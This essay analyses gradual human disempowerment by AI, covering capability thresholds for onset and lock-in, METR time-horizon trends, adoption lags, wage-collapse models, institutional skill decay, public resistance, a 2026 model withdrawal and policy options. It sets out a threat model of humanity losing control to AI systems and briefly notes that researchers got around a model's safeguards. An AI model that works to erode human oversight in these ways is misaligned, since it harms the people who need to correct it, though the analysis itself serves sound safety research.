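In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain why onset and lock-in need separate treatment. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A ministry that has delegated nearly everything but could still replace its AI system or revoke the system's authority has not reached that point.

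### Would today's AI be enough?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI can cause serious problems of control without surpassing people in every field, if institutions use it very widely or connect it to important decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software that wasn't AI to take decisions away from officials, so for some functions slow failure can clearly begin at a low level of capability. But courts could still overrule Robodebt, and the government abandoned it.

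Suppose AI companies stopped improving their models today, and every organization spent the next twenty years adopting them. Claims clerks and junior programmers would probably lose much of their bargaining power. But even the best agents fail on most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so employers would still need competent people to check and redo the work. They would also still need nurses, electricians and soldiers. Existing AI could therefore cause onset in many institutions, but it would probably cause lock-in in few. This guess could be too optimistic, because organizations can get far more out of a fixed technology by redesigning work around it for twenty years, as factories did with electric motors.

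### Better than people at almost everything

Kulveit and colleagues often assume a higher capability level. They expect disempowerment to come from "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions." Yet they conclude that it could happen "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities." This raises the question of how AI could outcompete people nearly everywhere without being transformative.

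The two statements are compatible if the first describes how good AI has to become and the second describes how it gets there. A capability that grows by 6 percent a month doubles in a year and grows about a thousandfold in ten years, even without a breakthrough in any single month. "Incremental" describes the size of each step and does not imply that modest AI is enough.

Kulveit and colleagues allow that the loss of human influence could start earlier, since they also attribute it to many small shifts in how institutions work. For example, firms may stop training people before AI can replace them, and a government can automate its army while most other work still needs people. The most consistent reading of their paper is that people begin to lose influence at a fairly low level of AI capability, but the result is an existential catastrophe only if AI competes with people almost everywhere.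 They don't claim to know where these thresholds lie, and they list finding them among the open research questions.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch suggests a more concrete way to test for lock-in, by asking whether automated industries could together sustain an economy without people. Until they can, people who do essential work keep some leverage. In 2024 Critch gave a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control after AGI arrives and go extinct as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate, but it puts the catastrophe at a capability level well above today's AI.

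In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe harms they consider serious but probably not existential, which arise when people and organizations use AI for their own ends and so amplify problems that society already has. These harms don't require very advanced AI, so the essay also implies a low onset level. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will reach anything like the lock-in level, because automating a task makes it cheap and people then move to work that machines can't yet do. The set of valuable tasks that AI would have to master therefore keeps changing.

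Their forecast describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, but they write "We do not know" about what follows it. Someone could accept their account of the next few decades and still expect lock-in afterwards. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether the damage done at lower capability levels accumulates until people can't undo it, or whether people keep finding new roles and repairing institutions as they go.

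### What a long lag does to the frontier

Slow adoption doesn't change the capability that slow failure requires, but it does change how far ahead the frontier will be by the time slow failure begins. If institutions deploy a given capability L years after it first exists, and the frontier doubles every T years, then

frontier at onset ÷ required level = 2^(L/T)

With a doubling time of six months (T = 0.5), the frontier doubles twice during a one-year lag, reaching 4 times the required level. During a five-year lag, it doubles ten times, reaching about 1,000 times that level.

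Calling an AI "twice as capable" means little without a unit, and the best-known one is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long it can work by itself.

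This horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

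METR released an updated version in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. The table compares that pace with slower ones.

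| Lag before deployment | Frontier doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times the required level | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 years | 8 | 64 | about 1,000 |
| 5 years | 32 | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

The top row resembles an AI company, whose staff can use a new model before anyone else. The three- and five-year rows are closer to a hospital. An AI company could therefore begin to lose control of its decisions to systems barely good enough to take them over. By the time a hospital began to lose control, vastly stronger AI would already exist.

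### How far the trend can be trusted

A frontier 100,000 times longer than a 40-hour working week would mean AI handling tasks of 4 million hours, or about 2,000 years of full-time work. No person does a single task of that length, so nobody could test the claim, and it's hard to say what it would mean. The table is useful for showing how sensitive the ratio is to the lag, but its bottom right corner isn't a forecast.

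Errors in the horizon itself matter less here than errors in the doubling time, because only the doubling time enters the formula. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But for a five-year lag, varying a doubling time of 3.6 months by 10 percent either way gives ratios ranging from about 36,000 to about 380,000.

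A more serious problem is that METR measured its trend on unusually tidy tasks. Most tasks in its earlier suite have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work, since the professional knows the project and has to deal with colleagues. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. AI with a programming horizon a thousand times longer than a programming job requires might therefore be barely adequate for running a department.

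The November update included some less clearly defined tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which evaluation is worth building resembles the work of ministers and managers more than fixing a program does.

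Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent success, horizons based on METR's data were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's models could reliably handle research tasks of only about 12 minutes. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours, because 80 percent success is a much stricter standard. Naam had to convert scores on another capability index into task lengths, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

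A constant 33-fold gap would only delay everything by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam finds that the horizon in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that horizon doubled only once a year, a five-year lag would put the frontier 32 times above the required level instead of 100,000 times.

The pace could also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to that summary, capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself probably accounts for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,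 and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio, so 4 becomes 16 and 1,000 becomes a million.

### How a lag shortens the time to respond

A factory that waited until 1920 to electrify could buy the motors of 1920. Similarly, an office that waits five years to subscribe to an AI service gets that year's model, not the one that first met its needs. The delay keeps the office behind the frontier only until it starts delegating. It may then hand its decisions to a system much stronger than the job requires. Such a system would make fewer mistakes, but its operators would probably understand less of what it does.

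This can bring onset and lock-in very close together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that lock-in requires 100 times the capability that onset does. At one doubling every six months, the frontier covers that distance in about 3.3 years. If institutions adopt as soon as AI reaches the onset level, they have 3.3 years in which influence is shifting but they can still reverse it. If they wait five years, the frontier is already past the lock-in level on the day they start. In general, this happens when

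L > T × log₂(lock-in level ÷ onset level)

Institutions could still have time to change course after adopting AI. Lock-in takes time as well as capability, because an office keeps its experts and procedures for a while after it starts using AI. Institutions could also choose weaker systems or restrict what strong ones may do. Neither protection depends on how long an institution waited to adopt AI, though one that used the delay to prepare would be in a better position than one that ignored AI.

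The formula also assumes that the lag stays the same as AI improves. If institutions adopt AI after two years instead of five because the frontier is already 16 times above the required level, the ratio never reaches 1,000. A very long lag therefore requires barriers to adoption that hold even when AI is very capable, and at that point a sudden takeover might happen before slow failure begins.

### Wages that rise before they collapse

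Economic data may not show that the onset level is approaching. The best-known reason to think so is a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh. In their model, human work consists of tasks of varying difficulty, and technology automates harder and harder ones. Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital, such as machines and computers. They can rise for years and then collapse before machines can do every task.

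A much simpler invented economy shows how this can happen. It has 100 workers and enough machines to do the work of another 900. It makes one product, which requires many different tasks in fixed proportions.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 200 | 2 | 100% |
| 80% | 500 | 5 | 100% |
| 89% | 909 | 9.1 | 100% |
| 91% | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
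| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

When machines can do half of the tasks, the 100 workers only have to do the other half, so the economy can make twice as much. Workers are scarce and some machines are idle, so workers receive all of the gain. This continues until machines can do 90 percent of the tasks, when every machine is in use. Beyond that point, the remaining human tasks no longer occupy all 100 workers, so some have to take work that machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's pay to the cost of hiring a machine.

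Wages, output and labor's share of income would all look good up to 89 percent. Output would not reveal the crash at all, since it keeps rising slightly and then stays at its maximum. Counting the tasks that still need a person and the machines that stand idle would give a more useful warning. Most employers in the 2026 surveys report no effect of AI on employment, which is consistent with the upper rows of the table but also with AI remaining a modest tool forever.

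A real decline would be less abrupt, because firms can substitute some tasks for others. With 1,800 machines instead of 900, the crash would come later, at about 95 percent. The decline is also not inevitable. Korinek and Suh also find that wages may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain for people, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The speed of adoption matters because the first column records what machines do in actual workplaces. If firms adopt AI steadily, investors have time to build more machines, which postpones the crash. If firms wait for years and then all adopt within a short period, automation could pass the threshold before enough capital has accumulated. Late, rapid adoption may therefore be worse for workers than steady adoption that starts earlier.

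A collapse in wages wouldn't necessarily reduce human influence, however, because the other 90 percent of income in the table goes to whoever owns the machines. Nobody would be poorer if each worker owned nine of them, but if a few people owned them all, those few would gain influence and everyone else would lose it.

### A model of decaying institutions

The lock-in level may depend on people as much as on AI, because reviewers who have lost their skills can't overrule even a mediocre system. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put dates on this process. Sahoo expects governments with very capable AI to chase visible crises, neglect slow risks and delegate more and more, until nobody in them can contest what the AI recommends. The central equation is

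capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δD − α)

Capacity is an institution's ability to contest and change AI recommendations. D is the share of its decisions about resources that the institution makes without human deliberation, which is close to the D in D = q × a × d. δ is the yearly rate at which delegation reduces capacity, which Sahoo sets at 8 percent. α is a further 9 percent loss that applies when people don't use their capacity. In a second relation, delegation rises as capacity falls.

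With full delegation and no practice, capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year, to about 6 percent of its original level after 15 years. Sahoo concludes that recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years if the decline is slower and 8 to 12 if it is faster. Registers in which people can challenge AI decisions postpone that point to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term institutions to about 38.

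Sahoo's equation contains only losses. Any quantity that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year eventually falls below any threshold above zero, and the percentage affects only the date. Even a loss of 1 percent a year would leave a tenth of the original capacity after about 230 years. Sahoo treats the threshold's appearance in all three scenarios as a sign that the result is robust, but the equation would produce it at any rate of loss.

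The two rates have very weak support. Sahoo cites a 2009 article, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, for the claim that unused cognitive skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month. That article is about how people forget words over seconds, and it argues that the passage of time isn't the cause. Sahoo cites an essay on superintelligence and corporate capitalism for losses when leadership roles change hands. For an 8 percent yearly loss after the privatization of British prisons, Sahoo cites a book from 1989, three years before Britain's first privately run prison opened.

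The arithmetic also has problems. Sahoo scales monthly losses of 5 to 20 percent to a yearly rate of 8 to 12 percent, but even 5 percent a month compounds to 46 percent a year. In Sahoo's test against the US budget, prevention spending falls from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, supposedly from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. But the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was roughly 5 percent of the total. A fall in prevention spending would in any case be weak evidence of what happens when officials delegate to AI. Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are very uncertain and that one country's budget is a narrow test, but the problems go beyond those limits, and the estimate of 15 to 20 years has no sound basis.

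The underlying idea, that institutions lose skills they don't practise, doesn't depend on the dates. How far the loss goes depends on training, which Sahoo's equation omits. If an institution loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year but trains enough new people to restore 5 percent of its original capacity, it settles at about 29 percent of the original level instead of falling toward zero. Whether that is enough to overrule an AI system depends on how capable the system is, which the equation also omits.

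## Whether slow adoption protects people or only delays the loss

Slow adoption gives people extra years, but those years help only if people notice what is happening and can still change it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change to give societies many chances to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene, but they warn that gradual disempowerment could weaken the means societies use to correct their mistakes.

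### Learning from other countries' mistakes

Delay helps most when AI spreads unevenly. Suppose twenty countries automate their welfare offices one after another over twenty years. Newspapers and courts can expose the first country's errors while most of the others still employ officials who can do the work, so later countries can avoid the same design. If all twenty automated in the same year, they might all make the same mistake. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, was costly, but other governments can read the public inquiry's findings before they build similar systems.

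This kind of learning requires harm that somebody can see and report. People who received a false debt notice knew something was wrong, but a population that is slowly losing bargaining power may have no single event to complain about. Other countries might even copy its quick services and growing economy.

### Will people resist?

People may also push back before anyone has proved that AI is harming them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes politics enough to redirect how societies develop, use or govern it. Opposition could then form before such AI exists. It could also rest on mistaken beliefs: if voters blame AI for a wave of layoffs, the political effect is much the same even if the real cause was bad management.

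Jedlička expects the response to differ between countries. The EU, with its tradition of worker protection and social security, may cope better with job losses. The Chinese Communist Party can control both how organizations use AI and what the public hears about it. These differences make a single worldwide process of disempowerment less likely, though competition could still push cautious countries to follow the others.

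Conflict could also arise within countries. People whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend further automation against people who have lost work or autonomy. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers, many of them highly skilled, may organize better than the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812.

The Luddites failed, but the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on their old scale. English farms still mechanized later, so the revolt only delayed the change.

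Jedlička's argument is a good reason to expect a wider range of outcomes than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show that the good ones are likely. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will save anyone or specify when a given mechanism would be decisive. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

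### Resistance so far

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, most American adults said AI was developing too fast. Yet about half of American adults use chatbots, so disapproval of AI's pace evidently doesn't keep people from using AI.

Some unions have won enforceable limits on AI and automation. The Writers Guild of America struck for almost five months in 2023 and signed a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024, and their contract keeps fully automated equipment out of the ports until 2030. Both groups could stop an expensive business by walking out, which most office workers can't do.

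In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work. In the model D = q × a × d, the Illinois law and the writers' contract both mainly limit delegation (d) and leave room for adoption (a). Limiting delegation is probably the most useful kind of resistance for preserving human influence, because it lets people benefit from AI without handing decisions over to it.

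Local opposition is often aimed at data centers. It may slow the growth of AI or raise its price, but it doesn't stop a distant ministry from delegating decisions to AI. Opposition to driverless cars affects delegation more directly, and California's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 shows that a state can still withdraw permission quickly. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt AI training data, but acknowledges that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread.

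### Habits, skills and sunk costs

Years of gradual adoption can make AI harder to give up. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four consecutive working days. Participants put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. One participant had once thought of AI use as cheating but now thought that people who didn't use it were only hurting themselves.

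The study also found benefits. Some participants got better help from colleagues than they had been getting from AI, and several felt their work was their own again. Six of the ten participants were students, all had volunteered, and everyone knew the experiment would soon end. Oh and colleagues didn't measure the quality of anyone's work, so the study is better evidence about habits than about lost ability.

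One student had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, doubted it was possible, and had little wish to learn how. People like this never acquired the skill, so they haven't lost it. Slow adoption could make this problem worse, because after a fast transition most employees still remember how to work without AI. If careers last 40 years and every new recruit learns the job only with AI, then after ten years a quarter of the staff will never have done the job without it, and after twenty years half won't have.

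Equipment and agreements also become harder to change. Jedlička notes that technologies often become entrenched because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate, even when they aren't the best available. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railways that used different track widths. Once the tracks were down, a company that switched to another width would have cut its trains off from the rest of the network. A welfare agency whose AI system exchanges records with those of banks and hospitals could face a similar problem if it wanted to go back to human clerks.

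People may also campaign to keep AI. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that roughly 13 percent expressed practical dependence, such as the user having built the model into their work. People who post complaints aren't typical users, so this figure is weak evidence of how common such dependence is. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) adds that the working habits people develop with one model may not carry over to a substitute, even one that can do the same tasks.

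### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, a small test of how users cope when they lose access to AI. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, and had given a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. That Friday, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

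The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At least one user barely noticed losing Fable 5. In *Your AI Model Can Vanish Overnight. Build For That*, Meyer (2026) describes switching to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in the middle of a routine task and carrying on. The consultancy Gartner advised companies to choose for themselves which work to move to another model, and to pause work that couldn't tolerate lower quality. It suggested ranking the affected processes partly by how autonomous and reversible they were.

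Neither account shows how most organizations coped. The withdrawal was also an easy test, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few companies could have rebuilt their work around it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that all the company's other models remained available, so the withdrawal tested whether people could switch models, not whether they could work without AI.

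A longer interruption of every model would reveal much more than the June withdrawal did. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, argues that a sudden loss of access gives cleaner evidence of a tool's effects than gradual adoption does, because users don't choose when it happens. The June withdrawal was sudden, but almost anyone affected could switch to another strong model the same evening.

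The episode is better evidence of what governments can do. On the day it received a single government order, Anthropic withdrew a model that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This is some evidence against the view that AI is already impossible to stop. But the government acted over a security concern, reversed its decision in less than three weeks, and had only one company to deal with. If Anthropic had published the model for anyone to download, no order could have recalled every copy.

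Other countries' reactions to the withdrawal could make the next one harder. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports proposals for India to spend $5 billion a year on its own AI and calls to embrace open-source models. These proposals would protect Indian users from decisions made in Washington, but they would not reduce India's dependence on AI, and the United States would be less able to switch off the AI that India uses.

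### How much is another twenty years worth?

Whether delay protects people depends on whether their ability to change course grows or shrinks while they wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has a 5 percent chance each year of recognizing its loss of influence and correcting it. Now suppose that habits, lost skills and sunk costs reduce that chance by 15 percent each year, to 4.25 percent in the second year.

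| Time available | Chance of correction if the yearly chance stays at 5% | Chance of correction if the yearly chance shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40% | 24% |
| 20 years | 64% | 28% |
| 40 years | 87% | 29% |

Extending the delay from 20 to 40 years adds 23 percentage points in the first case and only about one in the second. The yearly chance could also rise if people learn from early failures and organize, as Jedlička's account suggests they might. Nobody has measured whether this chance is rising or falling. If it is falling, a policy that keeps institutions able to reverse course could be worth far more than one that only slows adoption.

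### What each side would do

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or preparing now to limit harms that nobody can fully predict. Governments would protect the free press, labor markets and whistleblowers, require reports of AI failures, and hire more technical experts. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to confine powerful AI to a few organizations through licensing, export controls or bans on downloadable models. They consider nonproliferation infeasible to enforce, and they worry that if many products relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all.

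They also want governments to remove barriers that hold back useful AI, which sometimes requires new rules. A 2000 US law helped electronic commerce by making electronic signatures legally valid, and use of small drones rose rapidly after regulators set clear requirements in 2016. They recommend that public agencies adopt AI at a moderate pace. Agencies that move too fast can lose trust, as New York City did when its chatbot told businesses to break the law, but if they move too slowly, private companies may take over basic government functions with less accountability.

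Kulveit and colleagues propose first measuring how much influence people are losing, then limiting AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to subsidize human participation in important sectors. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them. To strengthen human influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent individuals' interests. A delegate could help someone keep up with automated negotiations, but if that person can't check what it agrees to, they have handed another decision to AI.

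Both programs include monitoring how people use AI, strengthening democracy and taxing AI companies, but they conflict over human review. Kulveit and colleagues would probably welcome a law requiring an official to decide every disability claim as temporary protection. Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws that classify decisions only as automated or not automated, because such laws discourage newer kinds of oversight in which nobody reviews each case. Which approach preserves more real control depends on whether officials would read the cases they sign and whether auditors would still understand the work.

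They also differ on how widely to spread powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition, open models and several regulators instead of one. Kulveit and colleagues see competition as a main cause of gradual disempowerment and think limits on AI will depend on international coordination, which becomes harder as more organizations and regulators have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control and advise governments to be ready to change course.

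Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they think that opposition to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI hold back progress. A ban on AI legal advice makes help more expensive for a tenant facing eviction, but it also keeps the legal system dependent on human lawyers. Anyone who wants to lift the ban has to weigh cheaper help against the value of that dependence.

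Many governments are promoting adoption. In August 2025, China's State Council called for more than 70 percent penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published that October, aims to mobilize about €1 billion to help companies and public services use AI. Such targets reward use whether or not people could still do the work themselves. Governments could attach a condition to the money, such as keeping enough trained staff to run essential services during an AI failure. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience and preserve some of the human influence that Kulveit and colleagues want to protect.

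### Signs that the brake is failing

Figures on how many people use AI can't show whether slow adoption is still protecting anyone. The measures Kulveit and colleagues propose include the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of GDP. The table adds others that follow from the evidence on human review and reversals.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Main difficulty |
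|---|---|---|
| Unchecked decisions | A growing share of important decisions stands without an effective human check | A signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the case |
| Time needed to revert | Institutions need longer each year to restore essential services without AI | Written plans may be too optimistic |
| Lasting withdrawals | Institutions soon reinstall AI systems that failed, without fixing them | Many reversals never become public |
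| Unsupervised spending | AI systems commit more money without human approval | Companies rarely disclose it |
| State revenue from labor | Taxes on pay supply a shrinking share of revenue | Ordinary tax reforms also change the share |

An agency could measure how often decisions go unchecked by planting errors in the AI's recommendations, much as security agencies send fake weapons through airport checkpoints. If reviewers catch only 10 of 100, the agency has little effective review, even if an official signs every case.

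An institution has to practise working without AI to find out how long it would take to revert. Many hospitals already rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day and would need 80 trained people to decide them without AI, but has kept only 20. They could decide 250 claims a day, so the backlog would grow by 750 a day. If training the other 60 took a year of 250 working days, the backlog would reach 187,500 claims. Few ministers would switch off a faulty system if it meant a backlog that large. If the office had kept 60 trained people, the backlog would be a third as large.

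A fall in state revenue from labor would probably be the last warning sign. Personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mostly on pay, make up roughly half of tax revenue in the average OECD country. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years before they collapse, so this revenue could stay high until shortly before the state stopped needing it. By then, officials might have stopped checking AI decisions, and agencies might no longer have the staff to make those decisions themselves.
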